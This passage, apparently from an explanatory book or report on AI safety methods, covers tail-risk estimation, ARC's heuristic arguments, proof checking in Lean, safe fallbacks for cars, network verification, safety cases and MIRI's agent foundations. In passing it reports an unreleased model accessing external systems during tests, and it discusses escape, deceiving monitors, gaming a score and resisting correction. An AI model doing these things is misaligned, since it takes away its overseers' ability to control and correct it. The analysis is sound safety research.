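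The method takes a lot of computation if a harmful answer can take many forms, because the developer has to generate many answers to each question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. The researchers steer the model to produce harmful answers more often, and then correct for the steering. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the ordinary model and 1 in 10 from the steered one. It will appear about ten times among 100 steered answers. Each appearance counts as 1/1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate is 10 × 0.001/100, or 1 in 10,000. Without steering, the developer would need about 10,000 answers to see it once.

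These forecasts improve on counting failures, but they only extrapolate to more questions from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume that later questions will resemble the test questions, and they point out that adversaries may change their questions in response to the model. Their largest experiments forecast over about a thousandfold increase in questions, while widely used models answer billions a day. The ten worst results can also vary a lot between samples. The test set may contain no example of a rare but very dangerous kind of question, in which case the curve won't reflect it.

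### Predicting success task by task

If a developer can predict success on each task separately, they can recalculate the overall success rate when the mix of tasks changes. For example, if a model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, its overall rate is 89.5% when a tenth of the tasks are hard and 67.5% when half are.

It is difficult to decide what makes a task hard for a particular model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then ran 15 language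 models on the questions and defined each model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

In the version that *Nature* published, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, whose abilities in three kinds of reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands 2 or less on all three, and the model answers 90.5% correctly. On the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it answers 13.3% correctly. GPQA, a set of science questions, demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, but the model does slightly worse on it because it also demands a lot of specialist knowledge. The creators of all these benchmarks described them as tests of reasoning, so a single score for "reasoning"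 would have predicted little.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict, from a question's ratings, the probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared this program with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text, and with a simpler program that uses a numerical summary of the words. The table uses the same measure as Needham's study, here the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher prediction than one it got wrong.

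| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the text did on familiar tasks, but they predicted it better when the tasks changed, which is when a developer most needs a prediction. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of four percentage points even on new benchmarks.

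Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of research it took part in, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the 0.88 that GPT-4o's predictor scored on familiar tasks. If so, it isn't the share of correct predictions, and the matching score for new tasks is 0.85. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the predictor's score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to a shortage of very difficult questions. That shortage also means that the scales need extending for the much stronger models of 2026.

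The method also works best for common failures. Suppose a system fails on 1 task in 10,000, and a predictor with a score of 0.75 flags the 1% of tasks it rates riskiest. If its scores follow bell curves, then in a million tasks it will flag 10,000 and catch eight or nine of the 100 failures. The 18 scales measure what a task demands, not a model's tendency to do harm, so they can't predict misuse or deliberate deception. Zhou and colleagues suggest that other researchers add scales for safety.

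### Estimating without running the system

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, wants to estimate a system's failure rate by reasoning about how the system works, without testing it on samples. A proof would be ideal, but proofs about large networks are very hard to find. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a weaker form of reasoning called a heuristic argument, which gives a best guess that later arguments can revise.

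Mathematicians habitually treat two events as independent when they know the probability of each but nothing about how they are related. They multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both events happen, then change the estimate if they notice a connection.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 0.0785², or about 6,162 times in a million.

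But they aren't independent. If *x* is odd, so is *x* + 2. If they were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time, but they are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Similarly, 3 would divide neither number in 4/9 of cases, but the true share is 1/3, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime brings a smaller correction.

| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
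|---|---|
| None | 6,162 |
| Division by 2 | 12,324 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,665 |
| Division by every prime | 8,136 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within half a percent of the true number, but nobody has proved that the formula used stays accurate as the numbers grow, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

The table also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Correcting for divisibility by 2 doubled the error, because the estimate did not yet include the other corrections that partly cancel this one. Christiano and colleagues accept that no method of this kind can improve with every argument. Overlooking a connection can also make an estimate completely wrong. For primes that differ by 1, presuming independence again gives 6,162 pairs, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring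 numbers is even.

Suppose an AI system does serious harm only when two events happen inside it at once, and each happens on 1 input in 1,000. A few thousand tests are enough to measure each event separately. If the two are presumed independent, the estimated rate of harm is 1 input in a million, which would take three million tests without serious harm to confirm directly. If someone then finds that the same unusual inputs trigger both events, the estimate could rise to 1 in 1,000. Unlike MYCIN's designers, someone who makes a heuristic argument states the presumption of independence openly, so anyone who finds a connection can correct the estimate.

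Mathematicians judge by experience which connections matter, and Christiano and colleagues want a program that can do this. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return an estimate. They list properties the program should have. For instance, its estimates for two quantities should add up to its estimate for their sum, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no method with all the properties they wanted. The program would also have to resist misleading arguments, since someone who wants a low estimate could present only the connections that lower it.

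### ARC's progress up to 2026

ARC has since applied the idea to neural networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC members, describes attempts to estimate how often small language models produce a particular rare output. Methods that used the model's internal workings did better than plain random sampling, but methods that treated the model as a black box did best.

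In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling in understanding what networks produce. The goal rests on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, a method that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate a quantity at least as well as someone can by running the network on random inputs.

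In May 2026, ARC reported success in estimating a network's average output over random inputs without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each unit adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the total.

For example, suppose a single unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A standard formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its output over 10,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.006. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs. If we assume they vary independently, their total also roughly follows a bell curve, so we can calculate its mean and spread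 and use the formula again. The method's error comes from dependence between these outputs, which more refined versions track from layer to layer.

For wide networks, ARC's method gave more accurate estimates than sampling for the same amount of computing, both in theory and in experiments. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC calls this an early step. ARC has also announced a public contest to improve on its methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

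The networks in these experiments were untrained and had random weights. Training creates connections between units, which make the presumption of independence fail. The paper also describes methods for estimating low probabilities, which matter more than averages to a developer worried about safety. It suggests that further work could make training more efficient where rare events account for most of the loss. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC eventually hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Training would then reward the model for any error that made the estimate too low, so the estimator would have to be robust against a model that had, in effect, learned to exploit it.

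If the plan worked, it would avoid one weakness of testing, because a model can't detect a test if it is never run. The plan would still need a description of the inputs the model will receive. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*. For now, developers of large models can't use it to estimate how often their systems will fail.

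## Adding checks and proofs around a heuristic component

Developers who can't estimate how often a model will fail can still try to stop its failures from doing harm. The planners that used functions written by language models did this by returning a plan only after confirming that it reached the goal. This kind of check gives a guarantee about the whole system, but the proof relies only on the parts around the model.

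### Checking each output

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. How someone found the proof doesn't matter. The guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bug that would let a false proof through, but a kernel is far easier to inspect than a language model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check formal proofs.

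In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found them using about $2,000 of computation, at the prices OpenAI charged for an earlier model. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that every problem had been open for at least ten years and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. A careful reader would also have Lean list the axioms each proof uses, because an author could otherwise assume the conclusion as an axiom.

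Six months earlier, OpenAI had published its proof attempts for First Proof, a challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. Experts had found a mistake in another attempt that OpenAI had been confident about, and they were still reviewing several more.

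Experts had to follow each argument in the First Proof attempts from beginning to end. Lean had already checked the arguments for the August results, so readers only had to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

People still need to check carefully that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this when stating a theorem about differences can get a valid proof of a different theorem. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reported that mathematicians found one of Astra's results less novel than it had seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

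A checker makes an unreliable source usable, but the source needs more attempts. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of attempts, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one, and the proof checker Lean will identify it. This works because Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof. If a checker instead accepted every correct answer and 1 in 1,000 wrong ones, about 9% of the answers it accepted would be wrong at the same 1% success rate.

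| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The checker is the same in every row, but on hard problems the model produces so many wrong answers that the few the checker misses outnumber the correct ones.

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The strength of the evidence a score provides depends on the task. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and anyone can confirm this by writing out the algebra. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The evaluator scored that rule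 by simulating past workloads, so a high score shows that the rule did well in those simulations but doesn't guarantee that it will do well on other workloads. The search also favours programs that exploit any gap between the score and what the engineers wanted.

Outside mathematics and programming, the harder problem is usually defining a correct answer. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies see general intelligence as combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. But nobody knows how to write "this is good medical advice" as a theorem in Lean. A checker could confirm that a prescribed dose is within the permitted range even if the drug is the wrong one.

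### Switching to a safe fallback

A driverless car can follow a command without proof that it is the best one, as long as we know the brakes can still prevent a collision afterwards. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex design around this idea in the 1990s. An untrusted controller normally runs the system, and a switch can transfer control to a simpler, trusted one.

The proof requires a *safe set* of states. No state in the set is a failure, and the trusted controller can keep the system in the set from any state in it. The switch must hand control to the trusted controller before any command from the untrusted controller could take the system out of the set. If the system starts in the safe set, it then stays there, however bad the untrusted controller is.

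Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop, where *v* is its speed and *b* its braking rate. The switch runs its check every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check, a neural network driving the car could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, which would take the car 2 metres further and raise its speed to 20.3 metres per second. Stopping would then take 25.8 metres. The switch can therefore leave the network in charge only if the obstacle is at least 27.8 metres away.

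Control barrier functions limit the network's commands gradually instead of taking over all at once. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, and define

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

The car is in the safe set when *h* is zero or more. A filter allows a command only if *h* falls no faster than γ*h* per second, where γ is a number the engineer chooses. *h* can then approach zero but never fall below it, because the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as *h* does.

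For the car, *d* falls at a rate of *v*, while an acceleration *u* changes *v*²/2*b* at a rate of *vu*/*b*. So *h* falls at a rate of *v* + *vu*/*b*. Requiring this to be at most γ*h* and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ −*b* + *b*γ*h*/*v*

With γ = 1 and the same speed and brakes, the filter sets these limits.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | *h* (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
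| 65 | 40 | 8 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 |

At 45 metres the network may hold its speed but not increase it, and at 25 metres the filter demands full braking. (A computer that issues commands at intervals also needs a small margin, like the one for the switch.)

Both methods depend on the braking rate. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared. If the switch left the network in control until the last permitted moment, the car would then hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 52 kilometres per hour. An engineer can design for wet roads, but the switch then has to intervene at about 54 metres instead of 28, so the car will brake unnecessarily early on dry roads.

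They also assume that *d* is right. A safe-set check that relied on the predictions of Uber's software in Tempe would have let the car continue towards the pedestrian. The fallback therefore needs its own way of sensing danger and a safe action to take, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight can't. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that driverless cars also carry monitors that check the design's assumptions during the drive and switch early to a backup system that has to meet fewer safety requirements.

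When a system moves in more complicated ways, people may be unable to write down a suitable *h*. Researchers then sometimes train a neural network as *h*, and must prove that it marks no failure as safe and that the system never leaves the set *h* describes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve such problems, from control tasks with two to six variables. The best tools settled all twelve, proving six of the networks correct and finding counterexamples to the other six.

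### Verifying the network itself

Most of the problems in the competition concern *local robustness*. Each problem specifies one input, such as a photograph, and a limit on how much each number in it may change. A proof shows that no combination of changes within the limits alters the network's label. Testing can't show this, because even a small colour image has thousands of numbers, which can change in far more combinations than anyone could test.

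A tiny network shows how the tools work and why they can be slow. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes A = *x* + 1, another computes B = *x*, and the output is A − B, which is always 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output exceeds 0.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit. A is between 1 and 2 and B is between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for A − B. This range is too wide to prove the claim, because the method does not account for A and B rising together.

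If we split the range of *x* into three equal parts and apply the method to each, it bounds the output between 2/3 and 4/3 in every part, which completes the proof. But splitting each of ten inputs into three would create 59,049 cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also bounds each unit by simple formulas in *x*, which would immediately show that A − B equals 1. It splits a problem into cases only when these bounds are too loose.

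The competition had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Its results varied across five groups of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
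| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the pixels change within limits | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence and its paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |

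The VGG-16 result shows that size alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, and their designers had simplified them for verification, but many of their verification problems remained unresolved. Language models also use transformers, usually with billions of parameters.

The properties are also much narrower than they may sound. The camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In the sentence problems, a language model first turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. A counterexample might therefore be a point that no real sentence produces. A robustness proof shows only that the label stays the same near one known example, so the network could still mislabel new photographs.

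Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A network trained to resist changes of 2/255 in each colour value labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the label both correct and robust for only 66.0%. For changes of 8/255, which are still hard to see, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these pictures correctly, but with no proof of robustness.

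The verifiers themselves gave some wrong answers. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none in the main track, although an AI coding assistant wrote it over two months. But the scoring couldn't expose every error. ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

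Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. A property proved for the exact network may therefore not hold for the program that runs it. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate checker can verify, as many SAT solvers already do. This would catch bugs in a verifier, though the checker would also have to account for rounding.

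### Modelling the world

A proof about a network's outputs does not cover their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, called *guaranteed safe AI*, that would cover both. These methods combine three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the AI produced a given output, and a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on this idea through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

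The proposal ranks possible world models, specifications and verifiers. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from people's general impressions of safety to a complete account of everything humans want in every context. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. Strong guarantees need a verifier near the top of its ranking, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need machine learning for many world models, and they consider using neural networks to represent concepts such as harm in the specification.

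Critics therefore object that the proof would rest on two heuristic parts. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols, and that models of biology, people or societies are at best rough approximations. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. One of the proposal's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A proof could show that the machine never produces a sequence on a list, but not that the list contains every dangerous sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone doesn't determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

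Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this bound is 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. The bound is therefore useful over long periods only if the model is extremely accurate. Using it also requires knowing ε, which raises the same problem as Barber's bound for conformal prediction.

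They suggest that, because people are especially hard to predict, the model should allow a set of possible human behaviours and the verifier should cover all of them. This is sound but can make a system very cautious. Suppose a pedestrian beside the road could step into a car's path within *t* seconds. The car avoids a collision if it passes within that time or can stop before reaching the pedestrian. Ignoring the car's length and any reaction delay, the car can always do one or the other only if its speed *v* is at most 2*bt*, where *b* is its braking deceleration. With *b* = 8 metres per second squared and *t* = 0.5 seconds, the limit is 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour. If the pedestrian is close enough to step out in a tenth of a second, the limit falls to about 6 kilometres per hour.

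Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. This doesn't follow so easily, because a dangerous AI would need to predict the results of one plan, which it could correct along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose, before it acts.

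Their last reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then look for the false ones, which they couldn't do with the unwritten assumptions in Uber's braking software. But this advantage mostly disappears if the world model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. The approach therefore looks strongest for narrow tasks where people can write both the model and the specification, such as translating a program into another language. The verifier would have to prove that the new program behaves like the old one, which is difficult but doesn't require a theory of human behaviour.

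### Safety cases

Companies train and release AI systems without a complete proof that they are safe, but they can set out their reasons for believing the systems are safe in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers took an interest in them. Because a safety case can combine proofs with test results and working procedures, its conclusion is a judgement about the evidence rather than a theorem.

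A company might need a safety case before a model is finished. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model acts and receives rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, and that the company was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. A safety case for restarting such a run might claim that the model will do no serious harm outside the company, and support this with three narrower claims.

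| Claim | Possible evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems | A proof that the network rules block every outside address, and attempts by specialists to break out | Whether the equipment follows the rules, and routes nobody thought of |
| Monitors would notice if it did | Staged escapes | Escapes unlike the staged ones |
| Staff could stop it before it did harm | Timed drills | Harm that happens faster than in the drills |

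Writing the argument out this way lets a reviewer attack each claim separately and see where the claims depend on one another. For example, a model skilled enough to escape might also be able to deceive the monitors, so the company can't simply multiply the two probabilities of failure.

The argument as a whole can also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of serious harm at 1 in a million, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Adding safeguards that reduced the estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the overall risk, while a review that halved the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it.

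## The argument that advanced AI needs a formal foundation

A safety case rests on a judgement about tests, drills and partial proofs. Some researchers think that no such judgement can justify trusting a system much more capable than people unless someone also understands why the system works. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the fullest statement of this view in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They call a smarter-than-human system *aligned* if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Their argument has four steps.

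1. A system that behaves well in tests may still behave badly in use.
2. If the system is very capable, its mistakes may be too serious for people to learn from by trial and error.
3. Justified confidence therefore needs a *formal foundation*, which consists of a precise statement of the problem the system solves and an account of why this particular system solves it.
4. Researchers can work out at least the statement of the problem before anyone builds the system.

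### The oscillator that became a radio

To show how tests can mislead, the agenda uses an experiment from 2002. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how Layzell tried to get an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without designing one. He linked ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. A program tried out switch settings, scored the resulting circuits, and combined the best settings to make new ones. For a target of 25,000 cycles a second, the score of a circuit with amplitude *a* and average frequency *f* was

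score = *a* + *k* × (lowest *f* / highest *f*) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

where *k* is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target. (At 60 cycles a second or below, the score was just *a*.) Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell found that he had to reward a strong output even if it was only noise. Otherwise the search had nothing to start from.

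In 10 of 20 runs, the program found a circuit within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted.

The radio is weaker evidence than it first appears. The reward for noise was an ad hoc fix, and the circuits exploited it. Layzell found the fault by looking at the output on an oscilloscope, so a better test was enough to catch it. In a more worrying case from the same paper, some circuits oscillated correctly until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and nobody had thought of the iron as a test condition.

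MIRI, in an older statement of its approach, adds that tests on a simulated board would have missed the danger, because the programmers would have simulated only the features they thought relevant. (MIRI also describes the circuits as avoiding the board's built-in capacitors, but Layzell supplied only transistors because he wanted an oscillator without capacitors.) But when the researchers simulated the successful oscillators, including the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. That would have warned an engineer that the model was missing something, but not what.

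Almost everyone agrees that tests can miss failures, but people disagree about how many of those failures a better test could find. Layzell could have moved his circuits to another room, for example, but only someone who suspected that the room mattered would think to do that.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In 2014 people could correct an AI system by switching it off and changing its code. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this would work on a system more intelligent than its operators. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal. A capable system with almost any goal would therefore have a reason to gather resources, deceive its operators and resist correction, and people could not rely on trial and error if the system stopped them from fixing their mistakes.

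*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reports an objection to this kind of worry from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argues that people skilled enough to build such a machine would also test it, and that a machine intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would understand what its instructions meant. Soares and Fallenstein had already answered the point about instructions by noting that people know evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Their example shows that a system can understand a goal without adopting it, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will behave this way.

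The claim about resources and deception applies to systems that pursue a goal consistently over long periods. How closely future systems will fit that description is an empirical question, and the claim has not been proved for any system that people are likely to build. Developers who build a series of gradually more capable systems might also catch an early one deceiving them while they can still switch it off, but this helps only if the weaker systems fail in the same ways as the stronger ones. The risk also accumulates with each new system. If each has a 3% chance of an irreversible mistake, twenty systems have a 46% chance of at least one.

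Trial and error is more workable than the argument suggests as long as mistakes stay small, but it becomes risky once they could be large.

### What a formal foundation would contain

MIRI uses a thought experiment to show what it thinks is missing. It asks how you would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible.

Programmers know in principle how to make a computer get a high score from an indestructible box. The computer could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works, discard those that don't fit its observations, and choose the actions that the remaining programs predict will score highest. This method doesn't require interpreting the hypotheses. But if the computer can open the box, the best plan is probably to alter it so that it always gives the top score.

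Diamond is harder because no box measures it. The program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the right kind of bonds between them. It also has to keep track of them when it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its description of the world changes. When MIRI wrote this, nobody knew how to write such a program even with unlimited computing power, so MIRI concluded that part of the problem was not yet understood in principle.

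Oscillator circuits illustrate what it means to explain why a system works. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor and a resistor that controls how fast it discharges. They can calculate the frequency from those two parts, so they know what it depends on. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how their evolved circuits worked, and when they swapped the transistors for supposedly identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They point out that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would rule out unconventional designs that might be better. Developers who want an explainable AI system might likewise have to accept a less capable one.

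People often have good reason to be confident in things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They had seen it work in a great many patients with similar bodies. But researchers didn't link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until around 1980, after some eighty years of use. Experience can justify confidence about common cases, but the argument for a formal foundation is mainly about rare or new ones.

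Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody can explain why a particular advanced system works before that system exists, so the research they proposed could provide only half of a formal foundation in advance.

### Poe, Shannon and theory in advance

Their example of such research is computer chess. In the early nineteenth century, audiences watched a chess-playing machine known as the Mechanical Turk. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that it had to be a hoax. He wrote that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position. A person was in fact hiding inside, but Poe was wrong that no machine could play chess.

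Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and then working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. A machine that examined a million lines of play per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

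Shannon therefore replaced the exact values with estimates, such as 9 points for a queen and 5 for a rook. He noted that such rules of thumb probably all have counterexamples. But the theory of perfect play defines the values they estimate, so they can be checked. Programmers have since worked backwards to find the true values of almost every position with seven pieces or fewer, and they can compare any program's estimates with these. Soares and Fallenstein say that before such a theory existed, it would have been very hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic. They want a theory that does the same for intelligence in general.

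In machine chess, practice sometimes came before formal theory. Shannon describes a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that one ending and needed no general theory. Practical programs later relied on alpha–beta pruning, which stops examining a move once one reply shows that it is worse than a move already found. According to *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy formulated it in 1956, at first without a formal specification. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published a mathematical analysis of it in 1975.

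Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often preceded theory. They claim that theory *should* come first where mistakes can cost lives, so inventions that succeeded without a theory don't refute them. But those inventions do suggest that theorists often need a working device to study, which makes it harder to develop the theory first.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Shannon chose it partly because its rules and goal are exact. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a beneficial outcome, and finding one may be harder than all the work that builds on it.

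Even where the theory exists, it may not justify much confidence. Go has the same theory of perfect play as chess, and KataGo's designers knew it. Their program still estimated its chance of winning at above 99% in games it was about to lose to the ring attack. The theory defines the correct estimate, but predicting where the program's estimates would be wrong would have required an account of how its neural network makes them. That account is half of a formal foundation, and it can't be written until the system exists.

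### Four versions of the case

MIRI calls much of this research "highly reliable agent design". People who defend this work expect different things from it, and Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for it.

| Version | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about how AI systems can fail | It may also help people build more capable systems sooner |
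| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about reasoning and goals, with or without an exact theory | Vague ideas may not help with real systems, and other research also clears up confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a system that people understand from the ground up | No such theory may exist, or it may be too hard to apply |
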